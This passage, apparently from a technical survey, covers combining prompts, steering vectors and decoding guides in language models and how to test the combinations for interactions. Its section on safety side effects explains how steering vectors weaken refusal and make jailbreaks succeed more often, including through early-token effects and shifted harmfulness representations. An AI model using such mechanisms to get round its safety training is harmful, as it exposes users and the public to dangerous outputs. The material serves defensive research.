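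The study recommends XML over JSON for prompts with several constraints, but its evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini. On the larger GPT-4o, the XML combinations fell 6.7 to 8.5 points short of the prediction, while the JSON combinations ranged from 3.7 points below it to 0.6 above. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini showed no general shortfall, with average interactions of +1.3 and +1.7.

The study attributes this difference to the model family. Another possible reason is that the GPT-4.1 models already solved 87% to 90% of problems with the plain prompt, so each factor alone could add little and the additive predictions stayed modest. Each model's eight interactions also share one baseline, which the calculation subtracts once and adds back three times, once with each separate effect. If an accident of wording made GPT-4o-mini's baseline 3 points too low, every interaction would come out 6 points too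 negative, so the fact that all eight are negative is weaker evidence than it appears.

### A prompt and a vector for the same behaviour

A prompt and a steering vector both change the residual stream, so they can reinforce or cancel each other, or one can add little because the other already produces the intended behaviour.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe all three cases with one formula. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as a particular persona. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for it, and a steering vector changes how likely the concept was to begin with. If p is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, then

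log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γN^(1−δ)

The left side is the log-odds of the behaviour, α is the vector's strength and N is the number of examples. The constant b sets the baseline, a and γ weight the vector and the examples, and δ reduces the effect of each additional example.

Suppose b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5. Without any intervention, the log-odds are −4, so p is 1.8%. A vector at strength 1 adds 2 to the log-odds and raises p to 12%. Four examples also add 2 and have the same effect. Together, the vector and the examples bring the log-odds to 0 and p to 50%, whereas adding the two separate gains in probability would give only 22%.

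With 36 examples, p is already 88%, and the same vector raises it only to 98%. Reversing the vector exactly cancels the effect of four examples. The effects of the vector and the examples add exactly on the log-odds scale in every case, but a team that measured probabilities would report a strong positive interaction in the first case and saturation with 36 examples.

The formula also predicts how many examples it takes to make the behaviour more likely than not:

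N* = (−(b + aα)/γ)^(1/(1−δ))

In the example, this is 16 without steering, 4 with the vector at strength 1, and 36 at strength −1. A negative vector therefore delays the switch without preventing it, which matters if a user fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They used up to 128 examples and steered at a single layer. After fitting the four constants, they predicted the results at steering strengths they had held out. Predictions and measurements had an average correlation of 0.98 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.97 or 0.98 on Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. For the switching points, the correlations were 0.91 to 0.97 on the three smaller models. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to show.

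The formula holds only for moderate steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, it worked for strengths between −3 and 3 for the psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist ones. Beyond some strength, steering overrode the prompt instead of adding to its effect, and the model's answers approached an even split between yes and no despite many examples in the prompt.

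The vector and the examples always concerned the same behaviour, so the results do not show what happens when a company combines a prompt for house style with a vector for honesty. The formula also describes averages over many sets of examples, so the effect of a single prompt may differ.

### Different tokens, different pushes

Prompts and vectors also differ in where they act. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured an instruction's effect at each token by running the same reply through a model with and without the instruction and subtracting the activations. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the effect was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others. It tended to be strongest at sentence boundaries and where the reply could become either more or less flattering.

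An ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. If a prompt pushes three tokens by 9, 0 and 0 units and a vector pushes each by 3, both push by 9 units in total, but together they push the tokens by 12, 3 and 3. The combination pushes harder on the token that the prompt already pushed strongly, and it also pushes the two tokens that the prompt didn't affect.

Later layers partly correct the mismatch. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a constant vector at one layer, the activations at that layer were further from the prompted ones than they were without steering, but in later layers they were closer.

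They also trained an adaptive vector to imitate the prompt:

h' = h + α max(0, w · h + b) v

The activation h determines the size of the push, as in MAT-Steer, but here the push can be exactly zero and has no upper limit. The method was tested on 12 kinds of formatting instruction, with and without the instruction in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed with single-layer steering. Both kinds of vector were trained to make successful prompted replies more likely.

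| Model | Neither | Prompt | Constant vector | Prompt and constant vector | Adaptive vector | Prompt and adaptive vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 72.5 | 11.6 | 78.9 | 62.8 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 66.8 | 10.7 | 74.2 | 54.9 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 61.8 | 19.0 | 77.6 | 62.7 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 85.7 | 13.4 | 91.5 | 66.1 | 93.1 |

On Phi-3-mini, the constant vector had no effect alone but added 6.4 points when combined with the prompt. A developer who tested the vector only on its own would have discarded it. The log-odds formula may explain this difference. If the log-odds of following an instruction are −6, a push of 1 raises the probability from 0.2% to 0.7%, which is easy to miss. If a prompt has already brought the log-odds to 1, the same push raises the probability from 73% to 88%.

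The adaptive vector has the opposite kind of interaction. On Phi-3-mini, the combination has the highest score in the row, but it is 33.6 points below what adding the separate gains would predict. That prediction is 123%, and a score cannot exceed 100%, so much of the shortfall was unavoidable.

The prompt and the vector may also contribute different things. Five of the 12 kinds of instruction include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a prompt can convey but one fixed vector cannot. Bas and Novak found a similar division on Llama 3.1 8B, where steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but far lower on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which requires specific knowledge. This suggests using a prompt for a role and a vector for a personality trait, but Bas and Novak did not test the two together.

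Adding the adaptive vector to the prompt lowered the coherence score from 81.5 to 75.5 on Mistral and by 2 to 4 points on Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 2B, but barely changed it on Gemma 2 9B. Heyman and Vandeputte write that adding steering to a prompt consistently improves instruction-following, but their results include one exception. Adding a constant vector at every layer of Gemma 2 9B lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 85.2% and coherence from 94.8 to 92.0.

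### Adding guides during decoding

In an early method of decoding guidance for language models, Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained small classifiers to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have some attribute. By Bayes' rule,

P(next token | text, attribute) ∝ P(next token | text) × P(attribute | text and next token)

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so a developer can include several attributes by adding one log-probability for each. This is correct only if the attributes are independent given the text. Suppose the model finds a formal and an informal word equally likely, and a formality classifier gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The formal word then gets a probability of 90%. If a "politeness" classifier mostly detects formality too and gives the same scores, adding it raises the probability to 99%, because the sum includes the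 same evidence twice. Overlapping steering vectors cause a similar problem by pushing twice in a shared direction.

Yang and Klein tested three classifiers together by having GPT-2 Medium complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The new line had to fit the metre, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. The unguided model never met all three requirements in 154 attempts, and a fine-tuned version met them 21% of the time. With the classifiers guiding generation, the success rate was 44%, about the same as for Shakespeare's own lines under the same strict automatic check. Text quality fell somewhat, with perplexity rising from 44 to 71.

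Other methods use whole language models as guides, often the same model with a different prompt for each attribute. They add the weighted log-probabilities:

log p(x) = w_1 log p_1(x) + w_2 log p_2(x) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a customer asks whether a refund will arrive by Friday, and it will not. One guide favours honesty and the other favours reassurance, each with a weight of ½. For simplicity, there are only three possible next words.

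| Next word | Honesty guide | Reassurance guide | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 5% | 25% |
| Perhaps | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Yes | 5% | 60% | 25% |

Before rescaling, the combined score is √(0.60 × 0.05) = 0.17 for "No" and √(0.35 × 0.35) = 0.35 for "Perhaps". "Perhaps" is now the most likely word, although neither guide ranks it first. Adding logarithms favours words to which no guide gives a very low probability. Here that produces an evasive answer and cuts the chance of the honest one from 60% to 25%. Raising both weights to 1 would make this worse, increasing the chance of "Perhaps" to 67%.

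Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Palette of Language Models*, address hidden overlap between guides. In their example, a guide for a child's tone also implies informality, so adding it to a guide for formal replies weakens the formal style. Their correction multiplies each guide's log-probability for a token by a further factor that depends on the probability the guide assigns to that token. In the version they tested, this factor varies only between about 2.4 and 3, so it has a fairly small effect on the balance between tokens.

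Llama 2 7B continued film reviews under two guides. One was for a very positive tone, and the other was for inoffensive language with slightly negative sentiment, added to create a conflict. Compared with plain addition, the correction raised the average sentiment score from 0.533 to 0.556 and lowered perplexity from 15.5 to 6.6. In the reverse test, which paired a very negative tone with slightly positive sentiment, the gain was 1.3 points.

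The correction may well help, but probably not because it removes overlap, since the conflict created for the test had little effect even without the correction. When the two guides were simply added together, the sentiment score stayed between 0.525 and 0.543 while their relative strength changed tenfold. Making the hidden sentiment agree with the main guide, instead of opposing it, changed the score by less than 1%. The comparison covers sentiment and perplexity but not toxicity, so it does not show whether the language stayed inoffensive.

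Guidance also depends on the token probabilities that earlier interventions produce. If a steering vector cuts a token's probability from 10% to 0.1%, a guide has to raise it about a hundredfold to restore it. Yang and Klein consider only the 200 most likely tokens at each step to save time, so their guides cannot restore a token that steering has pushed out of the top 200.

### Combining methods in one library

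AI Steerability 360, the IBM library, lets a developer combine all four kinds of intervention in what Miehling and colleagues call a steering pipeline. The pipeline first does any training its methods need, such as extracting a steering vector from examples, and then generates text like an ordinary model. A benchmark tool runs several pipelines on the same task and can vary a method's settings to show how the intended effect trades off against quality.

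Even a single method can require a search for the right strength. Miehling and colleagues tested PASTA, which increases the model's attention to chosen parts of the prompt, on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Strengths of about 10 to 15 gave the best balance between instruction-following and response quality, and both declined at higher strengths. Tuning PASTA together with a second adjustable method would take much longer, since trying six strengths of each means testing 36 combinations instead of six.

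The paper reports one joint effect, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The same Qwen model was instructed to be truthful. PASTA increased the model's attention to that instruction, and a decoding method called DeAL looked ahead along several possible continuations and selected among them. Some settings of PASTA and DeAL together balanced truthfulness and informativeness better than either method alone. The paper gives no figures for this result, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

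Miehling and colleagues suggest that PASTA makes the candidate answers more varied and gives DeAL better ones to choose from. But focusing the model's attention on a single instruction could just as easily make the candidates more alike, and DeAL would still benefit if they were better on average. Measuring the variety and average quality of the candidates with and without PASTA would help distinguish these explanations.

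## Side effects on safety behaviour that nobody meant to change

Even a company that adds only one steering vector is combining it with the model's learned refusal of harmful requests. Steering shifts the same activations that refusal depends on. If a vector for a concise house style also makes the model easier to misuse, a company that tests only conciseness will not notice. Adapters carry a similar risk. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models less safe.

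### Counting the side effects

Siu and colleagues built a benchmark of 18 datasets that covers nine areas of behaviour: refusal of harmful requests, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steer a model towards one goal at a time (fewer hallucinations, less bias or fewer refusals) and then score everything else. Steering towards fewer refusals tests how easily safety training gives way. The main tests apply five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Three add a vector, and two remove a direction from the activations.

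Their entanglement score summarises the spillover:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over the untargeted datasets)

Squaring the changes stops a gain in one behaviour from cancelling a loss in another, as can happen with the net steering effect. Suppose steering changes four untargeted scores by −12, +4, −2 and 0 points. The squares average 41, so the entanglement is the square root of 41, or 6.4 points. The two harmful changes, −12 and −2, account for 148 of the 164 squared points, or 90%.

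The real results follow the same pattern. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes were only about half of the total but made up 84.3% of the entanglement, measured in squared points, because they tended to be larger. The table shows the entanglement in percentage points, with the harmful share in brackets. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harmful.

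| Behaviour affected | Steering to remove refusals | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | target | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | target |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Honesty | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
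| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

Judging by the table, the experiments that deliberately removed refusals produced about 72% of the total squared change, so they largely determine the overall figure. For the two well-meant goals alone, the harmful share is still just under 80%, but the changes are much smaller.

Reasoning scores hardly changed in any column, so a company that checked only a general ability test would miss most of the spillover. Averages also hide large differences between models. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In another test, two methods that made Llama's moral judgements more accurate also made it more biased.

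Some of the smaller entries may be noise. Each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts, so a change of 3.7 points amounts to four replies. Squaring the changes also makes random variation in either direction show up as positive entanglement.

In the top row, steering against hallucination or bias changed refusal by less than one point, but these results come from settings that passed a filter that rejected any intervention that noticeably changed the model's replies to ordinary instructions. In one test without the filter, steering Llama against hallucination led it to answer some harmful requests, even though a gate limited when the steering acted. The benchmark also measures refusal only on plainly worded harmful requests.

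### More useful and easier to misuse

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models with up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steering worked, and the models largely kept refusing plain harmful requests, but they became substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safety training, often by disguising a harmful request. This happened even when the steering method was explicitly designed to preserve refusal of harmful requests.

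Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, measured the damage from two vectors that a company might well use. One makes a model more willing to answer, and the other makes it reply in JSON, a structured data format. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 400 harmful requests.

The willingness vector lowered Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 0%, but raised its rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 2% to 38.5%. Some loss of safety is unsurprising because this vector is the reverse of a refusal direction. The JSON vector is stronger evidence of an unintended effect because it has nothing to do with refusal. It raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON replies from 61% to 74%, and the model's share of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

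In Xiong and colleagues' results for Llama 2, the effects of the JSON steering vector and an automated jailbreak attack are nearly additive, although they call steering a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks. The share of requests that succeeded was 77% with the attack alone, 11.5% with steering alone, 88.75% with both and 0% with neither, so the interaction is 88.75 − 77 − 11.5 + 0 = 0.25 percentage points. The combination is still less safe than either part, because adding steering made about half of the requests that had resisted the attack succeed.

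Their explanation is that safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of a reply, by making an opening such as "I can't" very likely. Steering changed the models' token probabilities most at the start of the reply, and a model that starts without refusing tends to continue without refusing. A JSON reply opens with a bracket, which may be enough to displace the usual refusal. The measurements show where steering has the most effect, but not that this effect causes the harm. Switching the vector off for the first few tokens would test this more directly.

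They also propose that steering makes the model's internal representations of harmful requests more like those of harmless ones. Suppose the model refuses any request with an internal harmfulness score above 0, and a plain harmful request scores 3 while a disguised one scores 1. A steering vector that lowers both scores by 1.5 leaves the plain request at 1.5, so the model still refuses it, but moves the disguised one to −0.5, so the model no longer does. This would explain why the models Goyal and Daumé tested passed the ordinary check and failed the adversarial one.

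The direct evidence for such a shift is weaker. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, the willingness vector moved 60.8% of harmful requests to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. Such maps distort distances, and the two percentages are nearly equal even though the willingness vector did more damage.

### Overlap with the direction for refusal

If a model represents refusal as a direction, a steering vector for another behaviour can change refusal too, just as it can interfere with another steering vector. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built a refusal direction in the usual way, from harmful and harmless prompts, and measured its overlap with vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness.

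In five of the six models, steering vectors made jailbreaks more successful if they pointed away from refusal and less successful if they pointed towards it. Under one simple attack, the correlation between a vector's overlap with refusal and the change in success rate was between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Depending on the vector, steering raised the success rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50.

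A vector's subject was a poor predictor of its effect on safety. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made models harder to jailbreak, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. A company that tested only harmful requests could mistake the change for an improvement.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, because the same amount of overlap accompanied a bigger change in safety. But they did not rescale the vectors to a common length, so longer vectors in the larger models could also explain this result.

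Subtracting the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction reduced the average change in safety by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. This subtraction is equivalent to including refusal in the matrix G with a requested weight of zero. Overlap with refusal is a good warning sign, but most of the damage must therefore come from something else that tends to accompany it. Li and colleagues suggest that models have several refusal directions, and that later layers may recreate the removed component.

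### Removing the part that weakens safety

Instead of relying on a known refusal direction, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which direction to remove from each vector. If r is that direction, with length one, the cleaned vector is

v* = v − (r · v)r, rescaled to the original length of v

Training starts from a random r and adjusts it to meet three goals:

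- On harmful prompts, including some jailbreaks, the steered model should give refusal words at least as much probability as the unsteered model does.
- On prompts that call for the target behaviour, the cleaned vector should produce nearly the same token probabilities as the original vector.
- On harmless prompts, steering should not make refusal words more likely.

Training maximises the first goal and treats the other two as limits. When r breaks a limit, the penalty grows until r is back within the limit. The limits matter because a model can become hard to misuse simply by refusing everything. Without them, a cleaned vector for Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals of harmless prompts by 50 points and reversed the intended effect. Training takes about 90 minutes on one data-centre processor for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

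Li and Kasneci cleaned vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They tested the vectors on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were not in the training. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded at strength 1. The last column compares the cleaned vector's intended effect with the original's, averaged over strengths 1 and −1.

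| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Cleaned vector | Intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 104.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 112.6% |

Cleaning removed all of the average damage in the Qwen models and over 90% of it in Llama. Refusals of borderline harmless prompts rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. The method also worked in the smaller Qwen model on a conciseness vector, which is close to what a company might use for house style. The original vector raised the average success rate of harmful requests by 8.0 points, while the cleaned one lowered it by 12.3 points and shortened replies just as much.

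Li and Kasneci's claim that cleaned vectors stay within 5 points of the unsteered model in every configuration holds only for averages over the three behaviours. With the cleaned corrigibility vector in Llama at strength 1.5, one kind of jailbreak succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering, compared with 47.2 points more often with the original vector.

The method may be better described as finding a safer vector near the original. The paper instead interprets the results as showing that the harmful part of a vector is separable from the useful part. But removing the part of a vector v along a suitable direction r, then rescaling, can turn v to any direction less than 90 degrees away. For example, let v = (1, 0) and suppose the second coordinate represents refusal, so v does not affect refusal. Removing the part of v along r = (0.6, −0.8) leaves (0.64, 0.48), which becomes (0.8,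 0.6) after rescaling. The "cleaned" vector now pushes towards refusal, although there was nothing harmful to remove.

In the smaller Qwen model, cleaned vectors cut the success of one jailbreak by 19 points at strength 1 and by 32 points at strength −1. A simple push towards refusal cannot be the whole explanation, because reversing the vector would then make the model less safe. Since the effect on safety is not proportional to strength, it is harder to predict what two cleaned vectors will do together.

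### Adding several cleaned vectors

A company with an honesty vector and a style vector could clean each one separately and add the results. If the model responds roughly linearly to small amounts of steering, adding two vectors that each leave refusal unchanged should also leave it unchanged. The Qwen results suggest some room for error, because the cleaned vectors made those models safer than they were without steering.

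But vectors that were cleaned separately may still be unsafe when added together. Each is at right angles only to its own r, and r differs between behaviours. The overlaps between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, so the cleaned style vector could still contain some of what the method removed from the honesty vector. Removing one shared direction is not enough to solve this. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of the three directions from a sycophancy vector, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 10.6 to 4.7 points above the unsteered level. Removing that vector's own r instead brought the rate to 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

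Small losses can also add up to a failure, as with the neuron that switched on only when two vectors acted together. If two vectors each lower a disguised request's harmfulness score from 1 to 0.4, each passes when tested alone, but together they lower it to −0.2 and the model answers. This can happen suddenly. Llama's corrigibility vector caused the 12.5-point increase at strength 1.5, but only a 1.0-point increase for the same jailbreak at strength 1. Adding a second vector can increase the total push by about as much as raising the strength from 1 to 1.5.

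Li and Kasneci do not report testing two cleaned vectors together. Siu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues also steer towards one goal at a time. For vectors at the same layer, a natural alternative is to clean the weighted sum α_A v_A + α_B v_B as a single vector. The company would have to repeat the training whenever it changed the balance between the two. It would also need a separate limit for each intended effect, because with a single limit on the combined output, the method could restore safety by removing most of the weaker behaviour.

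## How to test a combination for unexpected interactions

Interventions that are safe separately may not be safe together, and a company can only find out by running them together. Suppose it has three steering vectors: one against toxicity (T), one for house style (S) and one for honesty (H). Each can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the model, called cells. The company runs the same prompts through all eight and keeps everything else the same.

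The numbers in this table are illustrative. Coherence is a score out of 100, and the other columns are percentages. Toxicity is high because the company would use prompts written to provoke toxic replies.

| Vectors on | Toxic replies | House style followed | Honest answers | Jailbreaks refused | Coherence | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 92 | 80 |
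| T | 20 | 30 | 58 | 91 | 90 | 79 |
| S | 20 | 75 | 57 | 88 | 90 | 80 |
| H | 40 | 29 | 72 | 89 | 90 | 79 |
| T, S | 10 | 73 | 55 | 88 | 87 | 78 |
| T, H | 20 | 29 | 69 | 90 | 87 | 78 |
| S, H | 21 | 70 | 64 | 80 | 86 | 78 |
| T, S, H | 11 | 66 | 54 | 71 | 78 | 75 |

Each vector alone changes the jailbreak refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points. If these changes were additive, the model would refuse 88% of jailbreaks with all the vectors applied, but it refuses only 71%.

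The jailbreak column represents a longer list of safety behaviours that none of the vectors targets. The company should also measure refusals of plainly harmful requests and of harmless ones, as well as sycophancy, bias and hallucination. The benchmark by Siu and colleagues has datasets for most of these. It scores multiple-choice answers by matching text and uses other models to judge written replies.

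The results table needs a separate column for each behaviour, because an overall score can hide a change in one of them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on harmful advice and tested them for changes in behaviour. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of alignment, the overall score did not change, even though the share of aligned answers to questions about self-interest fell by about 18 points. The entanglement score would register such a change but not show which behaviour had changed. The table also needs raw scores for the three targets, since a difference such as the net steering effect can improve merely because other behaviours got weaker.

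### From eight scores to interactions

The company does the same calculation for every column. For honesty, the separate effects are −2 points for T, −3 for S and +12 for H. The interaction between S and H, with T off, is

I_SH = Y_SH − Y_S − Y_H + Y_0 = 64 − 57 − 72 + 60 = −5

The same formula gives 0 for T and S, and −1 for T and H. The three-way interaction uses all eight cells:

I_TSH = Y_TSH − Y_TS − Y_TH − Y_SH + Y_T + Y_S + Y_H − Y_0

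= 54 − 55 − 69 − 64 + 58 + 57 + 72 − 60 = −7

This is how much one vector changes the interaction between the other two. With T on, the interaction between S and H is 54 − 55 − 69 + 58 = −12, 7 points lower than with T off.

Adding the separate effects to the baseline predicts 67% honest answers from the full combination, 13 points more than the measured 54%. The four interactions add up to that gap (0 − 1 − 5 − 7 = −13). *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* reported only the equivalent of this total, not the individual interactions. Here the largest is the three-way interaction, which pair tests can't detect, so a company that had tested every pair would still have expected 61%.

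Statisticians usually summarise each factor by its main effect, the average change it causes across all settings of the others. The honesty vector changes honesty by +12 points on its own, +11 when added to T, +7 when added to S and −1 when added to both. Its main effect is therefore +7.25 points, even though it lowers honesty by a point when combined with both T and S, the only version the company plans to deploy.

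The most useful comparison for a deployment decision is between the full combination and each version with one vector removed. Removing T would nearly double toxicity, from 11% to 21%, and removing S would cut adherence to the house style from 66% to 29%. Removing H would not reduce honesty and would bring jailbreak refusals back to 88%. Coherence also fell by more than expected from the separate effects, which suggests that the combined steering is too strong. The company might therefore lower all three strengths and test again instead of removing a vector.

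### Fixing the scale beforehand

In the toxicity column, the rate is 40% with no vectors and 20% with either T or S. The rate to expect from both together, if they do not interact, depends on the scale:

- **Subtraction:** each vector removes 20 points, so both together leave 0%.
- **Multiplication:** each vector halves the rate, so both together leave 10%.
- **Log-odds:** each vector cuts the odds of a toxic reply from 0.667 to 0.25, a factor of 0.375. Both together leave odds of 0.094, or 8.6%.

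At the measured rate of 10%, the interaction is 10 percentage points on the first scale, zero on the second and slight on the third. A team that chooses the scale after seeing the data can report whichever result it prefers, so it should write down its choice before the test.

Percentage points are a natural choice for deciding whether to deploy, because they measure the replies that users will see, but they work badly near 0% and 100%. If each vector had removed 25 points, subtraction would predict a toxicity rate of −10%. Log-odds can't produce impossible rates, and Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of a prompt and a steering vector add on that scale.

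Some results do not depend on this choice. Adding S to T lowers toxicity from 20% to 10%, which is an improvement on any scale. The honesty vector helps when used alone but slightly hurts when combined with the other two, and this reversal also holds under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores.

### How many answers each cell needs

Interactions take far more data than simple differences, because each cell contributes its own noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models that extends easily to four cells:

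n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here n is the number of prompts per cell, δ is the smallest effect the company wants to detect, and V is the variance that one prompt contributes to the result. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect.

When the true rate is near 50%, a single yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.25. If every cell uses different prompts, the four variances add up to V = 1. Detecting a 5-point interaction then takes 7.85/0.0025, or about 3,100 answers per cell. A 5-point difference between two cells takes half as many per cell, and a 5-point three-way interaction takes twice as many. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of answers needed in each case.

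Using the same prompts in every cell helps because differences in their difficulty largely cancel when the company calculates the interaction prompt by prompt. Random variation in the sampled answers remains. Miller considers a set of prompts for which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A third of the variance then comes from differences between prompts and two thirds from chance, so reusing prompts can reduce the number of answers needed by at most a third. If prompt difficulty has a correlation of 0.9 between cells, the company needs about 2,200 prompts instead of 3,100.

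Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces the effect of chance. With ten answers each, about 310 prompts are enough. This means fewer prompts to write, but still about 3,100 answers to generate per cell. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier answers, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between prompts.

Paraphrases of a question do not count as separate prompts when estimating error. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest in six versions each and based the error estimates on the 30 questions instead of the 180 versions. Miller found that, on one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

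Small safety tests can miss serious damage. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only differences of at least 11 to 23 points between two models. An interaction involves four cells, so with similar noise the same test would reliably detect only interactions of at least about 16 to 33 points.

Testing many interactions at once produces false alarms. Three interventions have four interactions per outcome (three pairwise and one three-way), so ten outcomes give 40. About two of those would look significant at the 5% level even if none were real. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, adjusts for the number of comparisons and estimates sample sizes for correlated prompts. Running one cell twice is also a simple check. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations, and the self-interest scores differed significantly in two, as expected by chance.

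### When there are too many combinations

Ten interventions form 45 pairs and 1,024 on-off combinations. If all ten make lasting changes and their order matters, there are also more than 3.6 million orders in which to apply them.

A fractional design tests a balanced selection of the cells. Its cost is aliasing, which means that some effects become impossible to tell apart. Suppose the company runs only four of its eight cells: T, S, H and all three together. It estimates the effect of H on honesty by comparing the two cells with H on against the two with H off:

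(72 + 54)/2 − (58 + 57)/2 = 5.5

The full set of cells gave 7.25. The four-cell estimate is inaccurate because T and S are either both on or both off in the two cells with H, while exactly one of them is on in the two without H. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of H with the interaction between T and S. A larger sample from the same four cells would make the estimate more precise but would not separate the two effects.

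With more factors, a fractional design can separate main effects from pairwise interactions. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the design and training of a small language model, including a different optimiser and layers that divide work among "expert" subnetworks. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations and repeated each with a second random seed. The study did not test behaviour controls, but its method applies to them too.

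The gains were mostly additive. The expert layers reduced the model's prediction error by 0.098 on average, while no estimate of a pairwise interaction exceeded 0.013. (Each estimate is half the interaction as defined here.) These small interactions were consistent between the two seeds, with a correlation of 0.94. A gate on the attention output reduced the error by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model but had no average benefit across the tested combinations.

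The interaction between the gate and the optimiser is still aliased with the three-way interaction among the other changes, so the measured value could come from either. A value near zero could result from two large effects cancelling out. Testing some of the missing combinations would help separate the two interactions, but repeating the same runs would not.

The repeats gave a much better estimate of the noise. Sengupta's first estimate, based on the spread of the effects within one seed, was about six times the actual noise and hid several real effects. For steering vectors, a useful repeat would rebuild each vector from new examples, because resampling only the answers does not show how much the result depends on the original examples.

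Fractional designs rely on high-order interactions being small, which is risky to assume for steering. When several small changes together cross a threshold, the three-way interaction can be the largest of all, as in the honesty example. With three interventions, all eight cells are worth running. With ten, a company could run the untouched model, each intervention alone, the full combination, and the full combination with each intervention removed in turn. These 22 cells show whether each intervention still helps in the deployed version, but not which pair is responsible if one doesn't.

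Overlap between steering vectors is of limited use for choosing which pairs to test. *How Far Can You Steer?* covered seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect that steering one behaviour had on the other. When signs were ignored, the correlation was 0.04, so overlap barely predicted the size of the effect.

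### Strength, order and random vectors

An on-off test covers only one strength per vector. Testing three vectors at three strengths each, plus off, would require 64 conditions. A smaller first test is to keep the vectors in proportion and run the full combination at, for example, 50%, 75%, 100% and 125% of the planned strengths. The 125% run shows how close the planned version is to failure. The lower settings can show that the combination works better at reduced strength, as Syed found when halving the strength of one of two weight edits.

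The company should choose the intervention strengths on one set of prompts and run the eight-cell test on another. Otherwise the winning setting will look better than it is, because part of its advantage on the first set is luck.

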